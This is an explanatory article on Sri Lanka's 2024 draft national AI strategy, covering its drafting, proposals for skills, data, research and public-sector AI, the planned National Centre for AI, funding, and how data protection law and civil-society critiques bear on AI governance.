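# Sri Lanka's draft National AI Strategy of 2024

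## Who wrote the draft strategy, and why?

*AI Sri Lanka 2028* is a draft national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), dated July 2024. A committee of volunteers prepared it for the government of President Ranil Wickremesinghe, with money and staff from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It sets out how Sri Lanka might build up its data, skills, computing and research, and how ministries and businesses might use AI. It also contains plans for governing AI and for a new National Centre for AI that would carry out the strategy.

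*AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology, is labelled "Draft Strategy for Public Consultation" on its cover. It is not a law, and it was not government policy when it appeared. In the foreword, the committee's chair, Romesh Ranawana, asked for several months of public comment "before its adoption by the government". Press coverage blurred the draft's status. Weerasinghe wrote in *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices* that the Presidential Secretariat had led the strategy's launch, which sounds like a finished policy. DataGuidance's *Ministry of Technology opens draft national strategy on AI for public consultation* (2024) reports that the ministry opened the draft for comment on 7 September 2024. Wickremesinghe lost the presidency later that month.

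### The crisis, and an earlier attempt

Sri Lanka stopped paying its foreign debt in April 2022, during its worst economic crisis since independence. Protesters drove President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office that July, and parliament chose Wickremesinghe to serve out the term. So the committee was writing for a government that had very little money and urgently needed growth, and it argued for AI on those grounds. It called AI "not merely an option, but a necessity" and said the technology would help the state do more with less and help local companies keep up with foreign competitors that were already using it.

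The evidence that AI can lift a country out of a debt crisis is rather thin. The committee pointed to projects abroad, including software that helped prevent water pollution in the United States and projects that improved traffic safety in Indonesia and hospital workflows in Pakistan. These are good reasons to think that AI can help with particular public tasks, but they have little bearing on the larger claim. The committee itself wrote in its conclusion that AI is no panacea.

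The idea of a national AI policy was older than the crisis. The Sri Lanka Association of Software and Services Companies (SLASSCOM), the trade body of the software and outsourcing industry, presented a draft policy framework to the minister for digital infrastructure in June 2019. It had worked with the ministry and with the state's Information and Communication Technology Agency (ICTA), according to Ada Derana's *SLASSCOM launches Sri Lanka's first Artificial Intelligence policy framework* (2019). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development arm, calls ICTA the government's "apex ICT institution". The ministry is roughly responsible for digital policy and ICTA for carrying out projects, though their roles have overlapped a good deal.

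Biyagamage (2019), in *SLASSCOM launches Sri Lanka's first AI policy framework*, listed the shortages that SLASSCOM wanted to fix: too few data science graduates, little research, low public awareness, no law to protect personal data and too few data sets. By 2024 Sri Lanka had addressed only the missing law, through the Personal Data Protection Act of 2022. The committee's diagnosis five years later included the other four shortages. SLASSCOM also wanted a central body, provisionally called Artificial Intelligence Sri Lanka, but had not settled whether the state, business or both should run it. SLASSCOM's chairman, Jeevan Gnanam, raised the question at the launch and gave the industry three to six months to debate it. The framework did not lead to a national strategy. Livia Martinescu noted in the South and Central Asia chapter of Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023)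 that, at the end of 2023, Sri Lanka was still among the countries that had only declared an intention to write one.

### Digital Strategy 2030

Alongside the AI strategy, the Ministry of Technology prepared a larger national digital economy strategy for the years to 2030, in consultation with the World Bank and a range of public and private institutions (Munasinghe, 2024, *National Digital Economy Strategy*). The government unveiled it in April 2024. It covers connectivity, skills, online government services, cyber security, digital payments and help for small firms. The first phase, to the end of 2025, was to focus on reforms and selected investments, leaving the more ambitious aim of a regional innovation hub for later.

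The AI committee built closely on Digital Strategy 2030 and borrowed its vision statement. That strategy aims at "a digitally empowered Sri Lanka for innovation, inclusion and sustainable growth", as quoted in the Daily FT (2024). The AI draft uses nearly the same phrase, adding "social good" and a reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The AI strategy also relied on Digital Strategy 2030 to create the Digital Transformation Agency, which did not yet exist and was to house the National Centre for AI.

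The ministry knew that this could happen. Five months before the presidential election, the Daily FT reported the ministry's warning that disruption after changes in political leadership was a recurring obstacle to its digital plans.

### From a meeting to a draft

The AI strategy began with a meeting at the President's Office in April 2023, where President Wickremesinghe told Ministry of Technology officials to form a task force of AI experts and prepare a concept paper. According to the President's Office, he said that computing and information technology contributed about 1.9 billion US dollars a year to national income, but that nobody knew how much of it came from AI, and he wanted officials to start measuring it. He also promised a billion rupees for AI in the following year, named Singapore and India as models, and said that the country would need "an institution and data". The draft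 kept much of this, including the institution. Its priority sectors do not include fisheries, which the president had singled out along with agriculture, health and education.

The task force became the Committee on Formulating a Strategy for AI (CFSAI). The foreword credits the president with appointing it, while *Committee to formulate AI usage begins deliberations*, in the Sunday Times, reported that the president's secretary had formed it and that it worked under the Presidential Secretariat. It began meeting in mid-June 2023 with 21 members and was to produce a strategy for 2023 to 2028 within three or four months, but took thirteen. Its instructions also called for quick, high-impact projects and a better position in the international AI readiness rankings, which affects how to interpret the rankings below.

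UNDP, which was on the committee, offered to carry out an AI Readiness Assessment of the country, combining a survey of the public sector with interviews of people in universities, companies and development agencies. *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (UNDP, 2023) reports that a team from UNDP's Chief Digital Office came to Sri Lanka in the third week of October 2023 to conduct the interviews, and that more than 80 officials from many ministries and departments attended the workshop that opened the survey. Kanaka Herath, the state minister of technology, said the assessment would supply data for the strategy.

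It did so only in part, because the assessment was still "forthcoming" when the draft appeared in July 2024. The committee instead cited preliminary findings from it, for instance on outages and a shortage of storage in the government's cloud. This was reasonable under time pressure, but people who wanted to comment on the draft had no finished assessment to check it against.

The committee's first substantial product was a white paper in March 2024. According to the Daily Mirror's *Five-year National AI Strategy to be unveiled in May* (2024), the white paper analysed the obstacles to AI in Sri Lanka and proposed a framework for using the technology to benefit society, raise living standards and keep the country competitive. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology (2024) invited comments by email until 26 April and also promised meetings and outreach. The full strategy was due in May, which left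 only a few weeks to consider the responses, but the committee took until July.

The July draft keeps the white paper's general approach. It too starts from the country's gaps, and it justifies action with the same aims of social benefit and competitiveness. Ranawana described the white paper as an initial vision and the draft as the result of consultations with a wider group and a study of other countries' approaches. It is harder to tell how much the public's comments influenced the draft, because the foreword doesn't describe them or identify any proposals the committee changed in response.

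### Who did the work

Ranawana was Group Chief Analytics and AI Officer at Dialog Axiata, a large telecommunications company, when he took the chair. He and his colleagues volunteered their time. Ranawana thanked UNDP for help that "went beyond funding". Its people played a key part in drafting the text, organised many of the consultation events and put the committee in touch with experts abroad. Sriganesh Lokanathan, a senior digital consultant at UNDP, was the penholder, who combined the contributions into one document. Ranawana, the committee member Yasith Fernando and UNDP's resident representative, Azusa Kubota, guided the process.

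UNDP was therefore funder, committee member, assessor and drafter. This was not improper, and a government still in default on its foreign debt could hardly have paid for the same expertise. But it raises a doubt about ownership, because few civil servants have a stake in the result if outside consultants write the draft and volunteers supply the ideas. The committee seems to have shared this concern, since it listed "lack of buy-in from state institutions" as a threat.

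The main committee had grown by July 2024. The published list has 29 entries, apparently for 28 people, as one member appears twice under two spellings. Eighteen of the 28 carry the title of doctor or professor. Counting the sub-committees, about 48 people took part. The original four sub-committees (policy, finance, legal and research) had by then become five, of very unequal size:

| Sub-committee | Names listed |
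|---|---|
| AI Foundations | 24 |
| Legal | 10 |
| Research | 8 |
| Awareness and Promotion | 2 |
| Finance | 1 |

According to Ranawana, the members came from government, business, universities and civil society. The list of members doesn't include their employers, so it can't be used to confirm this. Many members were clearly academics and technologists. The Sunday Times also mentioned economists and legal and finance experts, although the finance sub-committee had shrunk to just its chair. Two members of the main committee, Fadhil Bakeer Markar and Deshani Senanayake-Godigamuwe, belonged to the UNDP team.

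The claim looks weakest for civil society. Apart from UNDP and the World Bank, the outside organisations that Ranawana thanked are the Ceylon Chamber of Commerce, SLASSCOM, a federation of information technology firms and two professional societies for computing. The committee expected AI to displace jobs and to change how rural people deal with the state, but he named no trade union, consumer group, farmers' organisation or human rights body that speaks for the people most affected. Some committee members may well have had connections to such groups.

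### What the committee found

The committee wrote that Sri Lanka had a technically capable workforce, strong English, some globally competitive technology companies and what it called the first comprehensive data protection law in South Asia. But it also wrote that the country had almost no presence in AI, with few specialised companies and little research. Universities had begun to offer AI degrees, but the country was short of advanced engineers and of people who could work out where AI would pay for itself in a business. Emigration was making both shortages worse. Many in the wider population lacked basic computer skills.

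Data was another problem. The government's open data portal, meant to let anyone download public data sets, had fallen into disuse. A 2021 study by the Global Data Barometer had placed Sri Lanka last of 15 South and East Asian economies for putting key data sets online in a usable form. This is probably the most informative figure in the diagnosis, because it concerns something the state either does or does not do. It is also directly relevant to the committee's argument that AI tools are easy to get and that the real value lies in the data a country holds.

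The first figure the committee gave was Sri Lanka's overall rank in the Oxford Insights readiness index for 2023, 95th of 193 countries. The country ranked 99th on human capital. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, compiles the index every year to estimate how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. Sri Lanka's overall rank had improved by ten places since 2022, and the committee acknowledged that this was mostly because the government had said it would write an AI strategy.

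The "Vision" dimension of the *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* consists of a single yes-or-no indicator for whether a country has a national AI strategy. Another yes-or-no indicator, under ethics, covers whether it has a national ethics framework. A government can therefore rise in the index by publishing documents, before any official has used an AI system or any student has taken a course. The 2024 edition counted Sri Lanka among the lower-middle-income countries that had "formalised their AI visions", according to the Tashkent Times, although the country had only a draft out for comment. The committee wanted to use the index to track the strategy's progress, and devoted an annex to improving the country's place in it. This would have been a partly circular measure of whether the strategy was working, because publishing the strategy could itself improve Sri Lanka's score.

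It is harder for a country to improve its rank in the World Intellectual Property Organization's (WIPO) Global Innovation Index by publishing a strategy. Sri Lanka ranked 90th in 2023, five places lower than the year before, and the committee drew attention to falling labour productivity, low foreign investment and limited research. WIPO (2025) ranked the country 93rd. It did best on infrastructure, at 66th, and was 105th for institutions and 121st for business sophistication. WIPO also found that Sri Lanka produced more innovation than expected for what it spent, so the problem seems to be largely how little it puts in.

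## What did the draft propose for skills, research, data and public services?

The committee wanted quick projects that would show people early on that AI could be useful to them. At the same time, it wanted slower spending on skills, data, computing and research, without which the quick projects could not grow. It favoured this combination partly because it expected visible benefits to win public support for the longer effort.

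The draft published by Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology spreads the work over three stages. The table leaves out the governance items, which begin with a Responsible AI Framework in year 1.

| Stage | Building capacity | Putting AI to use |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Data governance framework; revived open data portals; awareness campaigns and first training courses; bulk cloud credits; research grants; National Centre for AI (NCAI) | Pilot projects in priority sectors; AI Playbook for the public sector; start-up grants; partnerships with AI companies |
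| Years 2–3 | Wider skills programmes; better computing, storage and connectivity; AI centres of excellence in universities | More public-sector projects; help for small firms; incentives for foreign AI companies |
| Year 4 onward | Accreditation of AI degrees; foreign research centres; shared public infrastructure for AI | Sri Lanka as a regional AI hub; AI in wide use across the economy |

The first year is crowded, with fourteen tasks including the governance items. Some tasks depend on others. For example, the NCAI was supposed to oversee the pilots, but the government had to create the NCAI in the same year. The strategy runs from 2024 to 2028, so if year 1 was 2024, the last stage would have given Sri Lanka only two years to become a regional hub.

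### Skills

The committee planned training for five groups: people who build AI systems, business leaders, public-sector decision-makers, specialists in other fields, and the general public. Most of the detail concerns the first group. State universities would add AI courses to computer science, engineering and other quantitative degrees, and start new degrees in AI engineering and AI science. Students in all other subjects would learn the basics of data and AI. The committee also wanted stronger mathematics and statistics teaching in secondary schools, which would probably take the longest to show results.

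Every public employee would have to take a course on ethics and the responsible use of data and AI. Senior officials would also learn how to design AI projects and choose suppliers. The government has fallen well short of its target in a similar but smaller training programme. According to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Performance Report 2024* (2026), a cyber security programme that began in 2020 was meant to train 10,000 government employees by the end of 2024 but had trained only 3,600.

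For engineers, the committee proposed "AI hubs", centres for developing and deploying AI, starting with a pilot at a major university. Each hub would train at least 40 apprentices a year. The main text's target is a 50% increase in the number of AI professionals, but the committee gave neither a starting number nor a deadline, so it is hard to judge whether 40 a year is a lot. If the country had 1,000 AI professionals, one hub alone would need more than twelve years to train another 500, whereas if it had 200, the hub could train the extra 100 in two and a half years. The Ministry of Digital Economy puts the whole IT workforce at 85,000, but that figure doesn't show how many are AI professionals.

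Some of the first projects were for children. Sources at the Presidential Secretariat told Weerasinghe that plans for 2024 included AI clubs in schools and films on the ethical use of AI, which the ministry would make with two universities.

### Research and language data

The draft proposed research grants for universities and companies working on problems chosen in advance, in fields such as farming, education and health. It also proposed hackathons, help for academics who wanted to turn their research into companies, and a fund of public and private money for riskier long-term work.

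The draft's most distinctive research proposal was to develop large language models and open data sets in Sinhala and Tamil. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and far less is available in Sinhala than in English. The committee wanted international projects and large technology companies to help create the data sets, and planned for the models to be used in schools and government services. The data sets would be useful even if Sri Lanka never trained a large model of its own, because foreign developers could use them.

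Collecting the text raises legal problems, though, which a research fellow at LIRNEasia, a digital policy think tank in Colombo, described in the Daily FT's *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation* (2026). Copyright in Sri Lanka lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. The law has a broadly worded "fair use" exception, but no court has decided whether it covers AI training, and the fellow suggested a licensing scheme. The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) also covers personal data that anyone can read online. Developers must normally tell people that they have collected it, which is hardly possible for millions of web pages. The act exempts them where this would take "disproportionate effort", and the fellow wanted the regulator to explain how the exemption applies to web scraping.

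### Data and computing

Each government organisation would get a data officer, a new post, to oversee how it collects, manages and shares data. The committee wanted to revive the disused open data portal and a separate portal for maps and other spatial data. Departments would share records through a National Data Exchange, which was already part of Digital Strategy 2030. A data governance framework would set rules on quality, access and protection.

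Much of this depended on policies that the government had not finished. The committee wanted to complete the rules on classifying information, sharing data and using cloud services. The Ministry of Digital Economy's *Progress Report* (2025) still listed the cloud and data sharing policies as drafts, which the ministry expected to finalise "soon". The LIRNEasia fellow wrote in May 2026 that the data sharing policy had been in draft for more than a decade.

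This seems a serious objection to the roadmap, because officials who are unsure whether they may share a data set will often refuse. The fellow thinks Sri Lanka has enough policy frameworks and needs to review them, along with how agencies store and structure their data, since AI systems need machine-readable data. The committee proposed a single framework to replace the existing data policies, which could end the confusion, but only if the government adopts it.

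The committee proposed that the government rent computing power before building its own. The government would negotiate bulk credits with international cloud providers, share them among agencies, universities and start-ups, and issue guidelines on how agencies could use foreign clouds without breaking the PDPA. It would then draw up a blueprint for a shared, energy-efficient national cloud, and later add a wider set of shared tools and infrastructure. This order makes sense for a government in default because it avoids buying expensive equipment before it's clear how much researchers and agencies will use. But the credits would eventually run out, and they wouldn't help with data that can't legally leave the country.

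### Private firms

Start-ups would get grants in the first year, with extra incentives for women entrepreneurs. Later they would get mentoring and places on exchange programmes with foreign incubators. Small and medium-sized businesses would get AI tools, training and support through the digitalisation programmes in Digital Strategy 2030. The draft also proposed a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test products under a regulator's supervision, and a model framework for sharing data between companies. Investors would get tax concessions and co-funding. The main text doesn't give grant sizes, the number of firms to reach or an estimate of what the tax concessions would cost.

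Companies may need less persuading to adopt AI than the committee assumed. Merl Chandana, a member of its AI Foundations sub-committee who leads a data and policy team at LIRNEasia, told the newspaper The Morning in December 2025 that AI was already in use in health, retail, transport, finance and e-commerce, and that it was inaccurate to think Sri Lanka had not widely adopted it. LIRNEasia's *National AI Strategy Archives* includes the remarks. If Chandana is right, grants to firms that would have bought AI tools anyway are a poor use of scarce money, and there is a stronger case for helping small firms than for subsidising adoption in general.

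### AI in public services

The committee expected AI to affect society most through the public sector. It named seven priority areas: healthcare, education, agriculture, public service delivery, public administration, transport and environmental sustainability. Weerasinghe's sources gave a somewhat different list, which included finance and public safety. They spoke of AI for diagnosing patients, satellite and drone data for managing crops, and "predictive policing" to anticipate crime, although policing is not among the draft's seven areas.

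The draft proposed that officials start each project from a specific problem and build a "minimum viable product", a basic version with just enough features for people to use. They would improve it in response to feedback and expand it only if it worked. An AI Playbook would guide them on how to define the project, make the business case, buy the technology responsibly and evaluate the results. Impact assessments would continue throughout each trial. A central office would keep a store of finished solutions and a pipeline of proposed ones, which should stop two agencies from paying for the same tool.

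An earlier government project shows why small early versions are a good idea. In 2016 the government began a Rs 40 million computer system for the Government Analyst's Department, due for completion in 2018. According to the National Audit Office's *Head 186– Ministry of Digital Economy* (2025), users tested the system when the work was 75% done and found that it did not meet the department's needs, and the project stopped. It restarted later and was still unfinished at the end of 2024. Giving a few users a rough version in 2016 might have exposed the problem for much less money.

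The committee also wanted AI to help public servants do their jobs, and preferred this to "mere automation". This aim is sensible, but it is in tension with the hope of cutting government costs, because the savings will be smaller if officials check everything an AI system produces.

#### The information chatbot

One proposed project was a set of chatbots to answer common questions about government services, mainly to help people in rural areas. They would work in local languages and run on a shared national platform. The committee did not apply its method to this project step by step.

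An agency would first pick a narrow problem, such as people arriving at an office with the wrong documents. Its data officer would collect the correct answers in Sinhala and Tamil and assign someone to keep them up to date. The agency would then use the Playbook to write a specification and choose a supplier, which would build a version covering a single service in one or two districts.

During the trial, evaluators would check how often the chatbot answered correctly in each language and whether people made fewer wasted trips. The chatbot would pass questions it couldn't answer to an official, whose replies would show what information it lacked. If the results were good, the agency would move the chatbot to the national platform, and other agencies could add their own services. Maintenance would then need funding every year, because a chatbot that gives outdated rules may be worse than none.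 The committee recognised that AI systems generally have this problem and proposed regular audits and updates.

#### Is speed a good idea?

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, objected to the emphasis on speed. Its *Submission on Sri Lankaʼs draft National Strategy on AI* (2025) argued that health, education and public services are the wrong places to hurry, because they involve sensitive data and errors there can do great harm. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered them to repay benefits.

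Small pilots partly address this objection by limiting the number of people an error can hurt, but a short trial may be too small to reveal that a system treats a minority unfairly. The objection is therefore much stronger for a system that decides who gets a benefit than for a chatbot that explains how to apply. The committee put both kinds of use in the same priority sectors and did not say which should come first. Access Now also asked for public registers of the AI systems that government bodies use. The proposed store of solutions could become such a register, but the committee described it as a management tool and did not promise to make it public.

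### The National Centre for AI

The NCAI would have been a private corporation funded by the Treasury and placed under the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which would have answered to the Ministry of Technology. The committee chose this form to give the centre autonomy and let it act quickly, while leaving general policy direction to the DTA. The DTA would have had to send AI projects through the NCAI.

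The centre would be responsible for the strategy. It would choose which initiatives to pursue and set targets for them, and revise both every year. It would also write guidelines, promote AI in government, run training and public awareness programmes, and work with companies, universities and foreign partners. A chief executive would run the centre under a board or steering committee. A separate AI Strategy Board would update the strategy each year, and a panel of Sri Lankan and foreign experts would give advice. An inter-ministerial committee would coordinate the work across government, and each agency would appoint an AI lead to work with the centre.

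That is a lot of supervision for an organisation meant to be agile, but it is still too little in one respect, because the NCAI would have evaluated its own work. The centre would have chosen the projects, set the targets and judged the results through its own monitoring and evaluation unit. The committee promised to publish the evaluation findings, which would help, but an outside evaluator would have been better.

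Accounts conflict on whether the NCAI existed. In September 2024 Weerasinghe, writing from the Presidential Secretariat, reported that it already employed AI scientists, engineers and ethics specialists. But according to the Sunday Times' *NCAI drives national AI strategy* in August 2025, the government would establish it "soon". Weerasinghe was probably describing the plan as if it were fact, since there was still no DTA.

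### Targets and missing annexes

Apart from the 50% increase in AI professionals, the main text has few measurable outcomes. The committee wanted Sri Lanka to become "a global leader in AI research" and to have one of the region's most vibrant start-up scenes. It put a preliminary list of initiatives in Annex 1 and preliminary detailed targets in Annex 2. The NCAI would decide the order of the work after assessing what the country could afford and manage.

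The consultation document only briefly summarises its twelve annexes (numbered 1 to 13, with no Annex 6), and the full texts do not appear to have been published. The missing texts include the detailed design of the NCAI and the plans for the apprenticeships, language models and chatbots. People who wanted to comment could therefore respond to the aims but not to the targets or detailed plans. This is a bad omission for a public consultation, and the ministry could have fixed it by putting the files online.

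### Money, staff and emigration

The committee wrote that the 2024 budget had allocated Rs 1.5 billion for AI. Weerasinghe gave the figure as Rs 1 billion, the sum President Wickremesinghe had promised the year before. According to the Daily Mirror's *Budget 2024 allocates Rs.3bn to promote digital economy*, the budget allocated Rs 3 billion for the digital economy as a whole, and the AI money may have been part of this.

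It is unclear how much of the AI allocation the government spent. The Ministry of Digital Economy reported spending Rs 958 million, or about 18%, of its Rs 5.34 billion capital budget in 2024, a total that does not separate AI from other work. If that budget included the AI allocation, the ministry can't have spent more than about two-thirds of the allocation, even if it spent nothing on other work.

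The National Audit Office found that the ministry had left Rs 4.46 billion unspent across 20 budget lines and finished only 8 of the 24 projects it planned to complete that year. The ministry responded that it would manage its estimates properly in future. The election and change of government must have slowed its work, but staffing was also a problem. The ministry had filled only 38 of its 94 approved posts, and one technology programme made no progress in 2024 because it had too few employees. The ministry would have struggled with the fourteen first-year tasks even with much more money.

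For 2025, the new government planned a "National AI Drive" costing Rs 750 million, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy. It also set aside Rs 300 million each for the National Data Exchange, workforce development and a start-up fund. The 2026 budget was much larger, with Rs 25.5 billion for the digital economy as a whole, as reported in Ada Derana's *Rs. 25,500 million budgetary allocation to develop digital economy in 2026* (2025).

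Press reports differ on how much of the 2026 budget is for AI and what it will fund. The Daily Mirror's *Rs.30bn digital injection proposed in 2026 to spur economic transformation* mentions Rs 750 million for innovation, including selected AI projects and AI and cloud facilities for research in universities and schools. The Daily FT's *Biggest boost to unleash digital economy* also reports Rs 750 million, but for an AI data centre. The Sunday Times' *Sri Lanka risks losing AI future without urgent investment push* lists Rs 750 million for AI and cloud innovation, research centres and scholarships, and another Rs 3 billion for AI development, data platforms and government data centres.

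IT specialists interviewed by the Sunday Times in November 2025 thought this was far too little. The newspaper reported that a single medium-sized data centre costs Rs 20–40 billion, and one chief executive complained that the country had no national AI cloud and no high-performance computing. An official at the Finance Ministry admitted that the money "will only help us prepare plans". Most of these critics were anonymous, and technology executives stand to gain from higher spending. Still, the cost of a data centre does show that the national cloud in the draft's later stages was unaffordable without foreign or private investors. The criticism applies less to the first stage, in which the committee planned to rent computing power.

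The committee accepted that the strategy would need a lot of money. It suggested public-private partnerships and help from international partners, and left it to a later investment strategy to decide who would pay for a national cloud. The main text does not include an overall cost estimate.

The draft proposed to discourage emigration by having the government work with companies on better pay and career paths. Sri Lankans abroad could contribute their expertise and contacts. The committee also hoped that wider use of AI by local firms would create jobs for the people it trained. But the universities and hubs would start producing engineers well before most of those jobs existed, and people with AI skills can easily find work abroad. The committee did not propose any way to keep them in the meantime, such as scholarships that require graduates to work in Sri Lanka for a few years.

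## How did the draft propose to govern AI and protect people's rights?

Under the draft from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology, government agencies would try out AI in the first year, but changes to the law would wait until the fourth year or later. The committee's reasons were that few organisations in Sri Lanka used AI and that the state had little experience of governing it. Officials would therefore begin with "a minimal set of necessary safeguards" and add more as they learned. The draft does not list these safeguards, so it is hard to tell what would have protected people in the meantime.

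### The seven principles

The committee based the strategy on seven core principles:

1. Inclusive and responsible AI, with benefits for all parts of society and respect for human rights.
2. Trustworthy and transparent AI, including privacy, security and fairness.
3. Human-centric AI, which enhances people's abilities rather than replacing them.
4. A focus on adoption and impact, with working solutions delivered quickly and improved over time.
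5. Agile and adaptive governance, with rules that change as the technology does.
6. Collaboration within Sri Lanka and with other countries.
7. Sustainable AI, in both environmental and financial terms.

The committee did not rank these principles, although they can conflict. For instance, the fourth principle favours giving people an early version of a system, while the second favours checking it for bias first.

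A separate list of ethical considerations is more specific about people's rights. The committee wrote that the people or organisations behind an AI system should be accountable for it, and that anyone it harms should be able to contest the outcome and have a clear way to seek redress. These were aims and did not give anyone a legal right.

### From guidelines to law

In the first year, the government would appoint a Responsible AI Advisory Council of experts from different fields. The council would guide the writing of a Responsible AI Framework, a set of principles, guidelines and best practices for developing and using AI. Officials would also study existing laws to identify AI problems the laws did not cover.

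The AI Governance Framework would follow in the second or third year and set out how Sri Lanka would regulate AI. It would apply more oversight to higher-risk uses and lighter rules to low-risk ones. In "critical domains", organisations would have to disclose their use of AI, explain how it works and, where necessary, keep a person involved in decisions. The draft did not define these domains or specify who would classify a use as high risk.

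The government would then assess whether regulators and companies were ready to comply, and plan its next steps accordingly. From the fourth year, it would amend existing laws and write new ones where amendments were not enough. Regular audits of AI systems would help enforce the rules, and judges and regulators would receive training.

This is a sensible order for writing good rules, but pilots in health, education and public services would begin in the first year, perhaps three years before the law was updated to cover them.

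Most of the early measures were voluntary. Companies could use a toolkit for assessing risks and managing AI systems, and the government would encourage larger firms to publish their own codes of ethics. The committee also wanted to adapt AI Verify, open-source software from Singapore for testing AI systems against governance standards. Companies would not have to run these tests or act on the results. Joining the regulatory sandbox would also be optional, but participating firms would have to meet legal and ethical requirements.

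The committee postponed action on five broader risks: harmful content from generative AI, intellectual property, competition, job losses and environmental damage. It thought nobody yet understood these well, so it proposed to study them and act "at the right time". Caution makes sense for online content, because hasty rules could restrict free speech. It is harder to defend for copyright, because the committee's plan for Sinhala and Tamil data sets depends on what developers may legally copy. The draft does not list surveillance or policing among its ethical considerations or the postponed risks.

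### Automated decisions and the data protection act

Section 18 of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* is the closest thing the country has to a binding rule on AI decisions. It lets people ask an organisation to review a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has, or is likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on their legal rights. If the organisation refuses, they can appeal to the Data Protection Authority, the regulator the act created, and then to the Court of Appeal.

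The right to demand a review of an automated decision has wide exceptions. It does not apply if another law or the Authority authorises the decision, if the person consented to it, or if it is necessary for a contract with them. In these cases the organisation must still follow any safeguards that the Authority sets.

Parliament changed these rules in October 2025. Under the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* (Parliament of Sri Lanka, 2025), section 18 also covers effects on constitutional rights, including equality and non-discrimination, according to the Data Protection Authority's *Application of PDPA in the Public Sector* (2026). Organisations must normally reply to requests within a month, free of charge, and give reasons if they refuse. They can extend the deadline to three months.

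Hans Wijayasuriya, a presidential adviser, told Biometric Update that the changes strengthened people's ability to challenge bias. The new constitutional wording does this, but the amendment also listed grounds on which organisations could refuse a review. One is "technical and operational feasibility", which an agency might cite if it could not work out why a complex model had produced a result.

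None of these rights is in force as of December 2026. Most of the act was due to take effect on 18 March 2025, but the government postponed it because public bodies were not ready, according to the Daily Mirror's *Personal Data Protection Act enforcement pushed back by six months* (2025). The amendment then removed the deadlines for starting the act and let the minister set the dates.

President Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who is also minister of digital economy, has now chosen 1 January 2027 as the date when the parts that set out organisations' duties take effect. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) does not include Part II, which contains section 18 and the rights to see, correct and erase personal data. Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026) points out that the order also leaves out the penalties, which can reach Rs 10 million for each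 failure to follow a directive.

The ministry's secretary, Waruna Sri Dhanapala, said in May 2026 that the government planned to bring the act into operation within a year of January 2027 (Fernando, 2026, *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027*). The rights may therefore take effect during 2027, but they have no official start date. The committee wrote prematurely in July 2024 that the Authority "currently" oversaw automated decisions. The Authority existed by then, but the clauses on such decisions had not taken effect.

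### An example: ranking people for welfare

Suppose a government department uses a model to rank applicants for a monthly cash benefit and pays the 10,000 who appear neediest. One woman ranks 10,400th because an outdated record lists a wage earner who has since left her household. Her protection would depend on how much of the strategy the government had carried out.

| Stage | Safeguards on the model | What the applicant could do |
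|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Responsible AI Framework, AI Playbook and impact assessments; optional testing with AI Verify | Complain to the department or through a public reporting channel |
| Years 2–3 | AI Governance Framework, probably with disclosure, explanation and a human check | Ask for an explanation and point out the error |
| Year 4 onward | New or amended laws, with audits and enforcement | Use any rights that those laws gave her |

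The committee wanted whoever designed, developed and deployed a system to be accountable for it. Here that means both the department and its supplier, but the committee did not explain how they would share responsibility. The data protection act does give the main legal duties to the department, as the "controller", because it decides why and how to use the personal data. The National Centre for AI would coordinate such projects, but the committee gave it no role in hearing appeals.

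If section 18 were in force, the woman could ask the department to review her ranking, then appeal to the Authority and finally to the court. In response, the department could point to a consent box on the application form or to a welfare law that authorised the ranking. It could also argue that the harm was not "irreversible" because it could pay her the missed benefits later.

Its best reply might be that an official had approved the list, so the decision was not "solely" automated. In the strategy, the committee wanted a person involved in important decisions as a safeguard, but under the act that involvement could take away the applicant's right to a review, even if the official approved thousands of rankings without looking at them.

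From January 2027 the department will have to keep its data accurate, appoint a data protection officer and assess the risks before it profiles people. Those duties might lead it to find the outdated record. But the amendment repealed most of the section on consulting the Authority beforehand, and the department will have to share its risk assessment only if the Authority asks for it. The woman will not yet be able to use the act to see or correct her record.

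Older laws would give some protection to a person who has been refused welfare. Merl Chandana of LIRNEasia discussed several of these laws with Munasinghe (2025) in *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*. The Constitution guarantees equality, and Chandana thought officials could interpret or amend the Right to Information Act to cover the government's use of AI. But a person who has just been refused welfare is unlikely to have the money or time for a constitutional case.

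### What Access Now asked for

Access Now made eight recommendations in a submission dated 6 January 2025, which was during the consultation that the new government opened after the election. But the submission was addressed to the original committee and responded to the July 2024 text. Access Now welcomed the draft's principles and focused on how to enforce them.

Access Now first recommended making human rights a separate core principle, so that officials could not sacrifice them for speed. The committee had already mentioned human rights under two of its seven principles, so a separate one might change little by itself. The recommendation also called for stricter safeguards in high-impact areas, which matter more. Access Now noted that the EU's AI Act treats AI in education and essential public services as high risk. It also cited a British algorithm for allocating liver transplants that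 researchers found to be biased against younger patients. It wanted Sri Lanka to have enforceable data protection, which the country still lacks, before developers built such systems.

The committee had not proposed any outright bans. Access Now wanted to prohibit several uses, including autonomous weapons, indiscriminate biometric surveillance, systems that identify people's ethnicity or disability, and AI that decides on its own who gets essential services. Its submission also criticised predictive policing, which Weerasinghe's government sources had included in their plans, as biased and often wrong.

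Its third recommendation was to require public bodies by law to list their AI systems in a public register. Each entry would include the system's purpose, the people it affects, the data it uses, the results of impact assessments and who to contact about an error. In the welfare example, the applicant could at least find out that a model had ranked her.

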